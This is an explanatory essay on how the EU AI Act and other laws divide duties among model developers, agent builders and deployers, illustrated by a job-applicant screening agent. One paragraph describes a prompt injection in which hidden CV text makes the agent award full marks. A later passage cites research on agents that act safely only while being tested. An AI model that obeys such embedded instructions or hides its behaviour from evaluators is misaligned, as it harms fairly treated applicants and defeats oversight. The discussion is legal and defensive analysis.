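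This is the right approach for recruitment. Suppose 400 people apply, the program puts ten of them at the top, and the recruiter reads only those ten applications. No one has checked the program's judgements of the other 390 applicants, so it has in effect rejected them, even though it only gives advice. However, the examples come from draft guidelines, which the Commission may update, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes.

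In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date the amendment entered into force, six days before many of those rules would have applied.

| Date | Rules that start to apply | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | Predictor |
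| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement, and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI | Both |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | Whole system |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for systems in regulated products, such as machinery | Whole system |

Until December 2027, the Act regulates the most advanced models much more strictly than most of the agents people build from them. But some rules for systems already apply, including bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

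### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a firm with five employees writes a wrapper around a large company's hosted model and sells the resulting agent to a chain of shops. The agent reads each job application, looks up the applicant's professional profile online, scores the applicant out of 100 and invites the ten best applicants to an interview.

| Party | What it supplies | Main duties |
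|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Predictor | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to the firm; if the model has systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks and report incidents |
| Five-person firm | Wrapper and goal | From December 2027, manage risks, check data, keep documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the agent is accurate, robust and secure |
| Chain of shops | Applications, email account and final decision | From December 2027, assign trained people to oversee the agent, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and applicants |

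The firm is the "provider" of a high-risk system, even though it may have written only a few hundred lines of code. *Article 25* of the Act requires it to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the model developer, on the information and technical access it needs, but a firm this small can't easily dictate terms to one of the world's largest companies. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but these would be voluntary. Since July 2026 the firm has also been able to complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if the developer breaks its duties.

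The shops are the "deployers". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the people who oversee the agent must have the authority and training to do so. If the shops have reason to think that using the agent as instructed poses a risk, they must stop using it and inform the firm and the authorities.

Suppose an applicant uses hidden white text in a CV to tell the model to give it 100 points, and the agent does so. The developer should have told the firm that the model sometimes follows instructions in documents. The firm should have tested for this and perhaps removed invisible text before the model saw it. The shops should have noticed that a weak application ranked first. All three have a relevant duty, which gives three chances to catch the problem, but each can also blame the other two.

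A single instruction can shift responsibility for a system. If the firm had sold a general office assistant and a manager at the shops told it to rank applicants, the shops would probably become the provider, because that changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The firm would have to help them with documentation and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This rule suits agents, since anyone can change an agent's goal by typing a sentence, but many managers won't know that doing so can make their employer responsible for the whole system.

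A different test applies to retraining. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that not every modification of a model creates a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if they use more than a third of the original training computation. Reward training can change a model's behavior with far less computation. If the firm trained the model on past hiring decisions, it would probably have no duties as a model developer, but it would still be responsible for the finished agent.

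### Where a freely published wrapper falls

If the firm had used a free wrapper such as mini-SWE-agent, the wrapper's authors would have no obligations to it under Article 25. The article's requirement for a written agreement exempts free and open-source tools, and the European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages their authors to document them. The exemption does not include general-purpose models, but it is hard to see how a developer who publishes a model for anonymous download could sign an agreement with everyone who uses it.

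A complete open-source agent is also mostly outside the Act. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts free and open-source AI systems unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or they fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. A programmer who published the same wrapper as "a free tool for ranking job applicants" could therefore have a provider's duties. An agent like OpenClaw, which can phone strangers, may fall under the transparency rules, but its developers don't have high-risk duties just because a user could have it screen applicants.

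Someone who runs such an agent at home for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer either. These exemptions spare hobbyists and researchers paperwork they could not manage. They also affect one of the easiest ways to make an agent, which is to download a wrapper and connect a model. The Act's duties for agents made this way fall largely on the model's developer and on whoever uses the agent at work.

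### How well the Act fits agents

The most detailed criticism, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), argues that the Act assumes a product with clear boundaries, a stable level of risk and distinct roles for the people responsible for it. But an agent can gain a new tool overnight, and several companies may each control part of it.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version with better tools did well in the office, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. They stress that the failure wasn't a single wrong output, and they consider the Act's performance measures, such as accuracy and consistency, poorly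 suited to a long series of actions.

A shop assistant of this kind would probably not count as high-risk, so those measures wouldn't apply to it. The criticism is less convincing for the agent that screens applicants, because that agent produces a ranked list, which the firm can test for mistakes and discrimination however many steps the agent took. The criticism applies more to general assistants, whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

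Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act itself focuses relatively little on deliberate misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. This division makes some sense because duties on system providers would do little to stop criminals, who won't register the wrappers they write or assess the risks. But it leaves protection against misuse mostly to model developers, who have little control over a model once its weights are public.

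Enforcement is similarly split between national authorities, which supervise many of the companies that provide and use AI systems, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. If the screening agent rejected women unfairly, a national authority could demand the firm's records but might need the AI Office's help to find out whether the fault was in the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other EU laws that apply, including rules on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability, so an applicant could have some legal protection before December 2027.

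### Other laws, by the component they target

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates models. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no equivalent of the EU's duties on a firm that builds a recruitment agent.

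Three proposals before the US Congress also focus on models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating agents because it would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

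China's draft export controls of October 2026 list agents as well as models and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, they would restrict running certain models abroad but not using them through a website or programming interface. A foreign customer could still build a wrapper around a hosted Chinese model, because the draft restricts who holds the predictor rather than what people do with its answers.

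Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the clearest contrast. It advises organisations to limit the tools, data and freedom to act of each agent they use, and to decide which steps need human approval. These measures concern the wrapper and its affordances, and a company can apply them whichever model it buys. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that prefers speed can ignore it.

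### Proposals to limit autonomy itself

Some researchers want rules about how much an agent may do alone. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, ranks systems by autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and, above that, whether to continue with another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code without limits set by people in advance.

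Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, because a mistake can pass through more steps before anyone sees it. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack and people checked other evidence before responding. They recommend partly autonomous agents that keep people in control.

The argument for keeping a person involved is strong when an action can't be undone and there is time to check it. Drawing a legal line from the scale is harder. Pi, the small program inside OpenClaw, lets a model write and run any code, so a strict ban at the scale's top level could cover software that hundreds of thousands of people already use. If running the code in an isolated environment counted as a sufficient limit, many agents could stay legal with only small changes.

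Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed a narrower ban in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). It would cover agents that are trained by reward to plan over long periods and are capable enough to be dangerous. They argued that such an agent might recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over, so no test could show that the agent was safe. Regulators could look for the large amounts of computing power that this training uses, which is easier than looking for wrappers. However, developers of open-weight models can't stop others from adding some reward training later.

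The main objection to limits on autonomy is that wrappers are easy to write and hard to detect, so a ban could stop honest companies from selling useful agents while criminals ignored it.

This objection is correct about individuals but less so about large organisations. A bank can't secretly let an agent approve its loans for long, because it has employees, auditors and customers who complain. China's restrictions on OpenClaw, for example, applied to institutions, so the government didn't need to find every copy of the program. Large organisations also run many of the systems whose mistakes would affect the most people.

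### Control through payments, accounts and other affordances

For everyone else, governments can regulate the companies that supply what an agent needs to act on the world. An agent that defrauds people needs a way to receive money, and one that runs for weeks needs a computer and usually several online accounts. Banks, telephone companies and cloud providers already have to identify many of their customers, and they can refuse a transaction without knowing which model or wrapper requested it.

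Suppose banks let new accounts receive at most €1,000 a day from strangers. A swindler who wanted to collect €1 million in 30 days would need at least 34 accounts that had passed identity checks. A better model might write more persuasive letters, but it wouldn't raise the limit. The rule would also work against swindlers who write their own letters, so banks wouldn't have to detect AI.

The same approach can work for physical materials. A company that makes DNA to order can check each ordered sequence against known dangerous ones, whether a person or an AI designed it. If an AI designs a harmful sequence unlike any known one, the check may miss it, so the screening would need to improve as models do.

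Controls like these do little when an agent steals its access, as in the espionage campaign. They also burden honest people, since a new shop may have good reasons to receive more than €1,000 a day. And if only a few countries have strict rules, agents can use suppliers elsewhere.

Suppliers might also want to know when a customer is an agent. The EU's Code gives identification as an example of a technique for making interactions between agents safer. With reliable identification, a bank could give an agent a lower spending limit than its owner has and ask the owner to confirm unusual payments. Dishonest users would not identify their agents, so the law would also have to hold account holders responsible for what happens through their accounts. For example, the Australian whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking would be responsible for the cancellation as if he had made it himself.
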